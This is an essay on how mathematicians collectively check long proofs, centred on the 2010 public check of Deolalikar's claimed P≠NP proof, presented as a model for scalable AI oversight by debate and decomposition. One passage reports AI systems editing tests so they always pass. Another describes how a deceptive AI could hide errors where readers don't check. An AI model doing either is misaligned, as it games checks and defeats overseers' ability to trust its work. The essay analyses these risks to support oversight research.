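# Distributed human checking of long arguments as a model for scalable oversight

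## Why long arguments are hard to check, and why AI oversight faces the same problem

In distributed checking, many readers test a long argument together, each competent to judge only part of it. Mathematicians resort to this when no single specialist can follow a whole proof. AI safety researchers have become interested in the same situation because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research reports that the people responsible for them cannot check alone.

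A proof derives a theorem from accepted assumptions through a series of steps. One bad step is enough to leave the theorem unproved, so a checker has to verify every step. Longer proofs have more steps that could be wrong. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 37 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and authors can often repair a broken one.

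Some proofs are too long for almost anyone to check in full. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales gives the example of Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper" in geometry, a 1,728-page preprint that took Almgren more than a decade to write and appeared in print only in 2000. Other mathematicians need its theorem, which says roughly that soap bubbles in higher dimensions are smooth. Hales wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it, and thought he would be very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) complains more generally that mathematics has outgrown the expertise of individual mathematicians. It adds that the knowledge needed to apply a theorem often differs from the knowledge needed to follow its proof, and that a flaw in the proof threatens everything built on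 the theorem.

### How mathematicians write and referee proofs

In published proofs, mathematicians leave out the steps they consider routine, because they are writing for other mathematicians and a text with every step in it would be too long for anyone to absorb, as Greiffenhagen (2024) explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. They also cite earlier theorems without proving them again. The reader has to supply the rest, and readers differ over what is routine. Even Euclid's first proposition has a gap. It constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and assumes that the circles cross, which Hales points out is not justified by Euclid's axioms. The circles do cross, so the omission did no harm, but in other proofs the omitted step contains the error.

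Before a journal publishes a proof, an editor normally asks another mathematician, the referee, to judge whether it is correct. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. There is usually only one referee, because a second full reading would double an already large amount of work. The interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, though some recalled spending fifty hours on a paper, or six weeks on nothing else. Many said that they do not read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, then for the place where the author must overcome the known difficulty of the problem. One would open a 70-page paper at page 37 to find that place. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second, which looked plausible.

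Referees seldom find outright mistakes this way. More often they report a gap, where they cannot see how the author gets from one line to the next, and the author can usually fill it. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One interviewee spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they did not think was correct, but they could not find an error. The editors accept this partly because they do not regard publication as the end of checking. Serious errors tend to surface later, when somebody (often the author) tries to use the result, so an error in a paper that nobody uses may never be found.

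Nobody knows how many errors get past referees. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019) estimated that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem, correcting his earlier statement that a third contained incorrect theorems. The evidence he describes comes from 51 reviews by one careful reader, a small sample for estimating a rate. Most of the editors in Greiffenhagen's study thought serious mistakes were rare. Both could be right if most faulty proofs have true conclusions and errors that can be repaired.

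Expert attention is scarce, and editors sometimes cannot find anyone to check a paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how a number theory journal returned a long paper on a well-known open problem about magic squares. The reviewer had declined to look for the error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to look for it.

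When a paper draws on several subfields, editors may ask for a referee from each, and then no single referee can vouch for the whole. A partial expert is a reader who can judge some parts of an argument but not the rest. In August 2010, partial experts examined online a 102-page draft that claimed to prove that P ≠ NP, which would settle the central open question of theoretical computer science. *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) listed serious objections from several of them before anyone had studied the draft in full depth.

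### Local and structural flaws

Whether a partial expert can catch a flaw depends on where it lies. An invented proof that every square number larger than 1 is divisible by 6 can illustrate this. The claim is false, since 9 is a square and is not divisible by 6. A number's prime factors are the primes that multiply together to give it, as in 36 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3.

1. Every square larger than 1 has an even number of prime factors.
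2. Every power of a prime has exactly one prime factor.
3. So no square larger than 1 is a power of a prime (from lines 1 and 2, since one is odd).
4. Every number larger than 1 that is not a power of a prime is divisible by at least two different primes.
5. So every square larger than 1 is divisible by 6 (from lines 3 and 4, since 2 and 3 are the smallest primes).

Line 5 contains a local flaw, which is an error that a reader can find by looking only at that step and its premises. The two different primes could be 5 and 7 rather than 2 and 3. The author can repair the line by claiming less. A number divisible by two different primes is at least 6, so every square larger than 1 is at least 6. Each step now looks sound, but the conclusion is still false because 4 is a square.

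The remaining problem is that the phrase "prime factors" is ambiguous. Line 1 is true only if repeats are counted, so that 36 has four prime factors, while line 2 is true only if they are ignored, so that 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has just one. Someone who checks either line alone will naturally read it in the sense that makes it true, and line 3 does follow from the two sentences as worded. This is a structural flaw, an error in how the parts fit together that no single step reveals. If an editor gave each of the five lines to a different careful reader, all five readers could approve. A reader who tries the number 4 will learn that something is wrong, but not where. It works better to press the author to say which count the phrase means, because either answer makes line 1 or line 2 false, and a reader of that line can then reject it.

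Mathematicians can also hand much of the checking to a machine. A formal proof, as Hales describes it, supplies every logical inference back to the axioms of mathematics. Its author writes it in a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel verifies the steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Translating the invented proof into Lean would remove its equivocation, because the author would have to define the count of prime factors before using it.

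*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a formal proof of 1,945,081 lines and rejects human line-by-line inspection as an unrealistic standard for accepting it. According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), the kernel that checks a formal proof does not verify that the formal statement expresses the informal claim, and it does not flag a theorem that assumes more than its source states. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, which this report calls the statement check.

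### Scalable oversight, debate and decomposition

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal that is outdated or wrong. The problem is whether people without medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. This matters during training as well as afterwards, because developers use such judgments to reward or correct the system. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming often edit the tests so that they always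 pass, and that some systems have gone on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with the choice of a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to judge the final point in dispute, not every destination and every reason for or against it. If both debaters are strong, this one line of argument is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory but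 say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Decomposition splits a question or argument into parts small enough for people to judge separately. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy. A person breaks a question into subquestions, an independent copy of the AI system answers each one, and the person combines the answers. In a debate, by contrast, the answers come from a debater with a side to defend.

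*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to novels. A model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could evaluate each stage without having read the novel, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting judgments from people who had read it would cost more than fifty times as much. The finished summaries contained important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. Missing the context resembles a structural flaw in an argument, because every stage can look acceptable to someone who sees only that stage.

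### The correspondence and where it may break

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) says that most scalable oversight methods ultimately aim to help a judge identify errors, and a referee has much the same job. A proof's author corresponds to the AI system being judged, specialist readers to limited judges, public objections to an opposing debater, and the proof's chapters to the subquestions in a decomposition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) makes a similar comparison to software, with one debater writing the code and the other reviewing it. If the match is close enough, cases where mathematicians caught or missed a flaw are evidence about how AI oversight is likely to go.

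Perhaps the most serious reason to doubt that the analogy is close enough is that an AI may be less honest than a mathematician. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that mathematicians leave gaps on purpose. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, want oversight that works even when a model is intentionally misleading its supervisors, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into subproblems too hard to solve. An honest author's errors are the ones the author missed, but a deceptive author could put an error where readers don't check, such as the plausible second half of an argument that a busy referee takes on trust.

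Public proof checking and AI oversight also differ in who does the reading. People who examine a famous proof in public are mostly volunteers who find the problem interesting and know something about it, and they can keep quiet about the parts they do not understand. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study easily found referees for very good papers, while nobody searched Fukui's paper for errors. A developer who relies on oversight needs verdicts on dull work as well. The judge may also understand much less of the material than a specialist, who can often reconstruct the reasoning in the chapter they know. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls for oversight that stays reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning at all, and warns that truthful evidence can still mislead through its framing. Limited judges also differ from one another, as *Humans Correct Their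 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports.

Mathematicians also share a standard of correctness. They argue about gaps in proofs, but Greiffenhagen's interviewees treat correctness as objective or very close to it. By contrast, an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science, the example Li and colleagues use, faces many choices with more than one defensible option. It must also follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then presenting the most surprising one. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the result without either having made a mistake, and adding more reviewers might not resolve the disagreement.

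Several kinds of evidence can help show how much of the correspondence survives these differences, but each has limits. Historical episodes involve real proofs and specialists, but people remember the dramatic ones, and undiscovered flaws don't appear in the record. Controlled studies can measure how often readers detect errors, but usually in texts much shorter than the ones that are hard to check. Complexity theory offers guarantees, but only for idealised debaters and judges. Experiments with actual people and models mostly use questions whose answers the experimenters already know. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual workaround, testing whether non-experts with AI help can match experts. The checking of AI-written proofs of new results in 2026 comes closer to the real case, but proof assistants can do much of the checking in mathematics.

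## The check of a claimed proof that P ≠ NP in August 2010

Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, wrote the claimed proof that P ≠ NP. His draft combined mathematical logic with statistical physics, and few of its readers knew both subjects well. The readers found its main flaws in about a week, working mostly in the comments of a blog. Most of what they wrote is still public and timestamped, so one can trace who noticed what and when.

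### The draft and its strategy

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believed that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody had proved it.

Deolalikar worked with k-SAT, a problem in NP. An instance of k-SAT is a list of clauses about n variables, where each variable can be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Each clause joins k variables, some possibly negated, with "or", as in "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Fast algorithms exist for 2-SAT. When k is 3 or more, the problem is as hard as any in NP, so a proof that it has no fast algorithm would show that P ≠ NP. Deolalikar argued by contradiction, roughly as follows.

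1. Suppose that P = NP, so that k-SAT is in P.
2. By a theorem of Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi, k-SAT then has a description in a logical language, FO(LFP), that builds up its answer in stages by applying one rule until nothing changes.
3. Each stage looks only at a small neighbourhood of each variable, so relatively few parameters are enough to describe the solutions.
4. In random k-SAT with k at least 9 and the right density of clauses, the solutions fall into exponentially many separate clusters, and describing them takes exponentially many independent parameters.
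5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so P ≠ NP.

Deolalikar had sent the draft privately to a few researchers. *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* (Lipton and Regan, 2013) reports that somebody leaked it against his wishes and that it appeared on Greg and Kat Baker's blog on 7 August. Experts ignore most claims of this kind, but this one attracted attention partly because Stephen Cook, who first formulated the P versus NP question, called it "a relatively serious claim" in an email quoted in Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*.

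### 8 to 10 August: sorting the objections

The main discussion began on Sunday 8 August under a blog post, *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (Lipton, 2010). Richard Lipton is a complexity theorist, someone who studies how hard problems are for computers. His colleague Ken Regan noticed a possible weakness in step 2 after reading the draft for about forty minutes, and he described it in a comment that evening. Regan knew from an old idea of his that a restricted logical vocabulary can be strong enough for all of NP and still cover only a small part of P. If Deolalikar's vocabulary was like that, P = NP would not give him the special kind of algorithm he needed. Nobody replied to Regan's comment, and answers to two others soon pushed it far down the page. A specialist set out the problem in full four days later.

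By Monday the blog was heading for 30,000 readers in a day, fifteen times its usual number. That evening Lipton and Regan sorted the objections into four groups, three about the logic and one about the physics, and credited the readers who had raised each. They warned that fixing one problem might not fix the others. On Tuesday Regan agreed with Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers, Gil Kalai and Suresh Venkatasubramanian to organise the material on a wiki. Regan also read all the comment threads to check whether they were consistent with one another, and posted clarifications.

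In *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP*, Lipton (2010) also suggested easier problems on which Deolalikar could try his method. One was to find a new proof of the known theorem that a very weak kind of computation cannot solve SAT. Such a proof would have given people some reason to trust the method on P. Deolalikar did not take up the suggestions.

### 11 August: would the proof make easy problems hard?

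On Wednesday Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, described the proves-too-much test, a trick he often used against his own attempted proofs but had no name for. The checker changes a proof slightly and works out what else the same reasoning would establish. If it would establish something false, the proof is wrong, even if nobody can point to the bad step. Lipton thought it was a warning sign even when the reasoning would settle an open problem, because a modest method should not settle a hard question by accident.

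One commenter told a story about the test. A young professor at Berkeley thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about the zeta function, and telephoned his former supervisor, Serge Lang. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function he had used. Without needing to read the proof, Lang told him it must have a bug, because another function had all those properties and did not satisfy the hypothesis.

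XORSAT was a difficult case for Deolalikar's draft. It resembles k-SAT, but its clauses use "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of the entries are true. Each clause is therefore a linear equation, and a computer can solve the system quickly by eliminating variables one at a time, as in school algebra, so XORSAT is in P. Yet Cris Moore, who works on random problems of this kind, pointed out that the solutions of random XORSAT also form exponentially many distant clusters. If such clusters made k-SAT hard, they would make XORSAT hard too. Aaronson, in *The ethics of scientific betting*, called this the simplest sanity check for any attempted proof of P ≠ NP.

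Deolalikar replied through Lipton's post. He wrote that 2-SAT was not a problem for the proof because its solutions never enter the clustered phase, and that XORSAT was not a problem because linearity gives its solutions a short description. A commenter answered the next day that this was circular. People know the short description of XORSAT's solutions because they know the algebra behind it. Perhaps k-SAT also has a short description that nobody has discovered, and the purpose of the proof was to rule that out.

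The XORSAT objection was still not decisive. Dimitris Achlioptas, another specialist in random k-SAT, noted that linear equations relate the centres of XORSAT's clusters to one another, and that there is no reason to expect this of k-SAT. A proof that relied on this difference could have survived the objection. The readers could not tell whether Deolalikar's proof relied on it, because he had never defined how to count parameters.

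### 12 August: a logic weaker than P

On Thursday, Lipton published a letter from Immerman to Deolalikar in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010). Step 2 of the draft relied on Immerman's theorem, and Immerman objected to how step 3 used it.

Two elements are neighbours if some relation connects them, and Step 3 needs neighbourhoods to stay small. A complete ordering relates every pair of elements, so it would make every element a neighbour of every other. Deolalikar therefore kept only the successor relation, which connects each element to the next. Immerman agreed that FO(LFP) still captures all of P with successor alone, but Deolalikar had added two false assumptions.

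One claim was that no stage of the computation depends on the order of the elements, because the final answer (satisfiable or not) doesn't depend on it. Immerman gave a counterexample. A rule can build the complete ordering from the successor relation by doubling the distance it covers at each stage, so after about log n stages it has determined which of any two elements comes first. A computation may do this even when its final answer doesn't depend on order.

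Deolalikar had also assumed that the rule only needs to build up a set of single elements, not of pairs or longer tuples. He proposed to treat each tuple as a single element of a larger structure. Immerman pointed out that the larger structure then needs relations leading from a tuple to its members and back, and these bring everything close together again. The pair (a, b) is next to (b, c), which is next to (c, d), so any two pairs are at most two steps apart. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the paper that proposed AI debate, had raised the same difficulty on Monday.

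Under these restrictions the logic cannot express every problem in P, so at best Deolalikar had shown that k-SAT lies outside some smaller class. Both errors were local enough that Immerman could quote the sentences that contained them, and a reader who knew finite model theory (the branch of logic involved) could judge them without understanding the physics. Venkatasubramanian noted that two other finite model theorists, Steven Lindell and Albert Atserias, had independently made very similar points.

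Deolalikar posted a three-page synopsis on Friday. In a footnote he wrote that he did not really need locality, and that a different property of first-order formulas would simplify the proof and resolve the logical issues. In *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old*, Lipton and Regan (2010) said they were disappointed that he had not engaged with Immerman's central claim, that the class in the proof was smaller than P. As far as they knew, nobody had disputed that claim.

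### 13 August: Williams's sign-flipping map

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, had argued from the start that the shape of a problem's solution set is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. On Friday afternoon he posted a version of the proves-too-much test that avoided the dispute about XORSAT by staying within SAT. A small formula with two entries per clause shows how the test works, and longer clauses behave the same way.

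(x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or not-x₃)

Writing the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order, the solutions are 010, 011 and 111. Pick any one of them, say 011. It gives the value 1 to x₂ and x₃, so flip the sign of those two variables wherever they occur:

(x₁ or not-x₂) and (not-x₁ or not-x₃) and (not-x₂ or x₃)

The solutions are now 001, 000 and 100, which are the old ones with the second and third digits flipped. The distances between them have not changed. One solution still differs from each of the others in one digit, and those two still differ from each other in two. But all zeros is now a solution, so a computer can discover that the new formula is satisfiable by trying it.

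Every satisfiable formula has a counterpart that is satisfied when all variables are zero, with the same number of variables and the same pattern of solutions, including clusters. Deciding whether all zeros satisfies a formula is in P. Inferring hardness from the pattern alone would therefore imply that this trivial problem is hard too.

One reader objected that this was a tautology, since building the partner requires already knowing a solution. Williams answered that the partner only has to exist and nobody has to compute the map quickly, because the proof would apply to the partner as much as to the original. By the next morning the reader agreed. Deolalikar had worked with a slightly different problem, in which some variables already have values and the computer must decide whether it can fill in the rest. Lipton and Regan adapted the map to that problem by flipping only the variables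 without values.

Gowers had made a related argument on his own blog that day. A computer can quickly evaluate a circuit wired together at random, but the circuit's set of solutions looks completely random. If the solution set of every problem in P had a short description, this set would have one too, and random-looking sets should not.

These arguments were about whether anything like Deolalikar's approach could work. Tao had already separated that question from whether the draft itself was correct. He had asked three questions, and his answers changed over two days.

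| Tao's question | Quoted on 11 August | Early on 13 August | Later that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the draft prove P ≠ NP after minor changes? | No | No | No |
| Does it after major changes? | Probably not, without substantial new ideas | No | No |
| Can the general strategy establish any non-trivial separation between complexity classes? | Unresolved and worth pursuing | Probably not | No |

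The grading gave people a reason to continue. Science News remarks that in ordinary peer review, Immerman's letter would probably have ended the matter. But readers of Lipton's blog still wanted to know whether the strategy could separate some smaller class from NP, and while they were working on that, Tao found the deepest flaw.

### 14 August: one term in two senses

On Saturday Tao traced the trouble to the notion that connected the two halves of the proof. Deolalikar's readers called a set of solutions "polylog parameterizable" if relatively few parameters could describe it. The description may use only the n variables of the original formula. Alternatively, it may add variables, such as the intermediate results of a computation, describe the larger collection, and then discard the added variables, a step known as projection.

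The choice can greatly change the size of the description. For example, a direct description of the 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s needs a table covering all 100 bits at once, with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, because no smaller group of bits gives any information about whether the number of 1s is even. If extra bits record whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, about a hundred tables of eight rows each are enough, because each extra bit depends only on the previous one and on the next bit of the string. Lipton and Regan compare this to geometry, where a solid with six faces can cast a shadow with eight sides, so a projection can be more complicated than the object it comes from.

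A fast algorithm guarantees a short description only if the description can include extra variables for the algorithm's intermediate results. Deolalikar's clusters could show at most that k-SAT has no short description in the original variables. Both statements can be true, so step 5 does not produce a contradiction.

This is a structural flaw with the same form as the double meaning of "prime factors" in the invented proof about square numbers. A logician could accept step 3 in one sense while a physicist accepted step 4 in the other. Tao found the ambiguity at the climax of the draft, on pages 99 and 100, where Deolalikar wrote of "the variables" without saying whether he meant the original n or a much larger collection. Tao commented that if Deolalikar had written down a precise definition, the difficulty would have been found much sooner, probably by Deolalikar himself before he showed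 the draft to anyone. Tao added that Deolalikar had instead proved that the two senses differ, for which the readers already had a half-page proof.

People had been asking for days what a "parameter" was, including an anonymous commenter, vloodin, who asked repeatedly. Lenka Zdeborová, who studies random k-SAT using statistical physics, replied that she had no idea what Deolalikar meant by the number of parameters, and that physicists never spoke of one. These questions amounted to cross-examination, which designers of AI debate later made a rule. Deolalikar was not in the threads to answer, so readers had to reconstruct possible definitions and test each one.

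Some objections also led checkers to others. Tao recalled that the errors in the logic had at first seemed the most serious. Checkers returned to the top level of the argument, and to the property that was supposed to separate k-SAT from P, only after those errors led Deolalikar to promise to remove part of the logical machinery. By then vloodin had noticed a simple proof, without finite model theory, that fast algorithms give short descriptions if extra variables are allowed. This repaired the part Immerman had shown to be flawed, but only in the sense of the term that was useless for step 4. Regan described the result as a choice of poisons, in which Deolalikar's proof either dealt with a class smaller than P or dealt with P but failed because of the gap between the two meanings.

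Tao compared the draft to a blueprint for a revolutionary car. In his analogy, the logicians had found faulty wiring in the engine, and the inventor had offered to fit a simpler one. Others had noticed that, according to the blueprint, the car would run equally well on tap water. He likened the projection problem to discovering that the fuel line didn't lead to the engine.

### The people who thought it a waste of time

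Some experts thought the draft did not deserve this much work. Russell Impagliazzo, a leading complexity theorist, wrote at midnight on Tuesday that he was distressed to see so many people spending time on it. He could find no series of lemmas leading to the theorem. He complained that readers were debating what passages might mean and would count the proof as invalid only if no possible reading of it worked. That standard gives an unclear author an advantage, because critics have to rule out more readings of a vaguer text.

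Alasdair Urquhart (2010) made a similar complaint in *P NP buzz*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, after reading Deolalikar's draft through. He had no objection to the general remarks and known material that made up at least three quarters of it, but he found the part with the actual proof far from rigorous. It presented its key notion through a rambling description and a coloured diagram, and it gave no proof of one crucial proposition. Urquhart did not think it was the community's job "to perform exegetical research on what he might have meant". The objection is fair, because the search for Deolalikar's meaning took up much of the week, and he could have spared the others most of it by writing down his definitions.

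Tao defended the effort by arguing that, without a common forum, dozens of experts would each have spent hours privately on the same groundwork. He thought the public discussion had probably saved time overall, though it made the time spent more visible. Nobody measured the time spent or the time saved. Science News reported that a dozen or so top researchers put their other projects aside for the week, and that there were over 1,000 comments.

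Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist on holiday, tried to avoid checking the proof. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, he offered to add 200,000 dollars of his own to the million-dollar Clay prize if Deolalikar won it for this proof. He admitted that he had not studied the manuscript in detail, but he had seen many competent attempts fail and expected this one to fail too. He also wanted people to stop emailing him for his opinion. Some economists and forecasters were delighted by the offer. One colleague worried that it would draw attention to snap judgments instead of technical evaluation, and others found it nasty. Aaronson later limited it to claims settled by 1 January 2019 and concluded that it had been counterproductive, because people's reactions depended on what they thought of his motives.

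His forecast was right, and it took far less effort than the blog discussion. But it could not help anyone repair the proof or judge whether the strategy was worth pursuing. If every expert had relied on the poor record of earlier attempts, they would have responded to a correct proof in the same way.

Mathematicians also disagreed about how to prevent another such episode. The logician Harvey Friedman wanted doctoral students to write at least one completely detailed proof, so that they would learn what a proof without gaps looks like. Tao doubted that more detail would have helped much, since a flawed paper by a serious mathematician can be fully detailed in 98 per cent of its pages and go wrong in the rest. He thought a precise outline that split the main theorem into a few key claims would have been more useful. Readers had to reverse-engineer such an outline for Deolalikar's draft, and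 serious obstacles to the method began to emerge at about the same time.

### From the first week to the first anniversary

Lipton's side had offered to pay for Deolalikar to visit Georgia Tech, but the visit never happened. Within days of the one-week summary, Deolalikar removed the drafts from his website but left the synopsis. Readers commenting on Lipton (2010), a September post titled *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"*, reported that Deolalikar had sent a revised paper to a journal and had stated on his website that he had fixed all the issues.

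A year after the leak, the claim had not been formally settled. Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim*, reported that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof, said that referees were checking it, and would not make the revised paper public. Lipton and Regan had by then concluded that online readers want quick assessments, which intricate arguments don't allow. Under that pressure, they thought, a slight shift in the meaning of a word, even "serious" or "proof", could cause a large misunderstanding. They also thought that an author who works mainly in another field will struggle to explain a new proof to specialists, and perhaps to understand their objections. That may partly explain why Deolalikar's replies so often missed the point of the criticism. By 2013 he had neither retracted the claim nor published a proof.

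### What one case can show

The record is good evidence of how the flaws were found. Specialists found the errors in logic by reading a few passages in their own field. People who knew about similar problems saw that the proof would establish too much, and most of them did not need to follow the logic. The double meaning was found later, after days of questions about definitions and after other objections had ruled out the material around it. Regan, who had some background in every field the draft touched, spent an afternoon looking for its central idea and did not find the double meaning.

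Some of this may not have required a crowd. Immerman thanked Deolalikar in his letter for sharing the paper with him, so private correspondence alone might have exposed the errors in logic. The case for collective work rests mainly on the projection problem, where Tao credited the way the different lines of inquiry had reinforced one another.

The episode cannot show how often such checking succeeds, because people did not choose this draft as a fair test of the method. Impagliazzo noted that two or three other papers claiming to settle P versus NP had appeared online that month, and that the main difference was that somebody had labelled this one serious. Few papers attract two Fields medallists and the person who proved the theorem they depend on. Experts also expected the claim to fail, so a group that rejected every such paper unread would have done just as well. Estimating a crowd's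 error rate also requires knowing how it treats correct proofs, and this episode did not include one.

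## Other flaws found within days or months

Readers checked Deolalikar's draft in public, and nobody could repair it. Between 1993 and 2024, specialists found serious flaws in five other prominent results, sometimes through private correspondence, and two of the five authors later proved what they had claimed.

### Wiles and the referee who kept asking

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. By the late 1980s mathematicians knew that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations. The conjecture was that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Andrew Wiles, of Princeton, set out to prove this for enough curves to settle Fermat's problem. He tried to show that two collections of objects, one connected with elliptic curves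 and the other with modular forms, were the same size. For this he needed an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. He tried to get the bound by constructing an Euler system, a family of linked elements that limits the group's size.

After six years of secrecy, Wiles told his colleague Nick Katz about his proof in January 1993. Both men described what followed in a PBS documentary. To check the argument without attracting attention, Wiles presented it as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students did not know what the calculations were for, and after a few weeks only Katz was still attending. He noticed no errors. Katz remarked that such material is almost impossible to follow without knowing its purpose. A judge in oversight by decomposition could face the same difficulty when shown a subquestion but not the question it serves.

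Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June and submitted a 200-page manuscript to a journal. Its editor divided the pages among six reviewers, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*. One of them, Katz, worked with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Katz spent July and August on nothing else, and emailed Wiles once or twice a day about lines that he did not understand or that seemed wrong. Near the end of the summer he asked a question that looked innocent. Wiles faxed him two answers, but neither satisfied him. By the end of September Wiles had accepted that his construction of the Euler system did not work.

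Katz had heard this part of the argument in the spring and, by his own account, missed the error completely. One likely reason is that a lecturer moves on whether or not the listener is satisfied, while a referee with a written text can spend weeks on one line. His questions amounted to cross-examination, which did not require him to know that the step was false, only that the answers so far had not justified it.

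Few people saw the manuscript, and the public learned of the problem only in early December, when Wiles announced that his calculation of the upper bound was incomplete. He did not know whether it could be fixed. His colleague Peter Sarnak compared him to someone fitting a carpet that might be too big for the room, which popped up in one corner when he pushed it down in another. Wiles and a former student, Richard Taylor, spent three months of 1994 trying modifications, without success. On 19 September, while trying to work out why the method failed, Wiles saw that the obstacle was the missing piece of an approach he had abandoned three years earlier.

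The number theorist Karl Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, announced two manuscripts on 25 October. In the long one, Wiles completed the proof by assuming that certain rings built from modular forms have a technical property. In the short one, he and Taylor proved that assumption. Dropping the Euler system made the new argument shorter and simpler than the old one. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles*, wrote that the second paper goes around the gap rather than closing it.

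### Nelson and Blum: errors that readers could find from the outline

Edward Nelson, also at Princeton, announced in late September 2011 that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. If he was right, one could prove any statement about whole numbers from those axioms, including false ones. He posted an outline of a book he was still writing.

Nelson's argument used Gregory Chaitin's theorem about the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that a consistent theory cannot prove that any particular number has complexity greater than some limit ℓ. The limit has to be larger for theories that take longer to describe. Nelson applied the theorem to a long series of restricted theories but kept ℓ the same throughout.

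Terence Tao objected in a comment on a mathematics blog that the series would contain more than 2^ℓ theories. Fewer than 2^ℓ descriptions are shorter than ℓ bits, so some of the theories must have longer ones, and for those Chaitin's theorem does not hold with that value of ℓ. Tao thought the outline too sketchy to count as a proof, but he could reconstruct enough of it to see where it would have to go wrong. Nelson first replied that the objection failed. After a further exchange he agreed with Tao, and he withdrew the claim on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. He also thanked Daniel Tausk, who had found the same error independently and written to him privately.

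In August 2017, Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted a 38-page proof that P ≠ NP. He started from the known result that monotone circuits, which use "and" and "or" but never "not", must be enormous to detect whether a network contains a large group of points that are all connected to one another. Blum claimed that one way of proving this also works for circuits that use "not". That would have proved P ≠ NP, because every problem in P has reasonably small circuits of that kind.

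Within days, readers pointed to a function that Éva Tardos described in 1988. It resembles the network problem closely enough that the same proof shows it needs enormous monotone circuits. But it is in P, so small circuits that use "not" can compute it. Blum's reasoning would also have applied to Tardos's function, so it failed the proves-too-much test. Unlike the XORSAT objection to Deolalikar's draft, this objection was decisive, because Blum had stated his conditions clearly enough for readers to check that Tardos's function met them.

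The test did not show which step was wrong. When Blum withdrew the paper at the end of August, he wrote that the proof was wrong and that he would need some time to explain precisely where.

### Babai's running time

In November 2015, László Babai of the University of Chicago announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. He claimed that it ran in quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Theoretical computer scientists celebrated the result as one of the most important in decades. Babai posted the paper, more than 80 pages long, that December.

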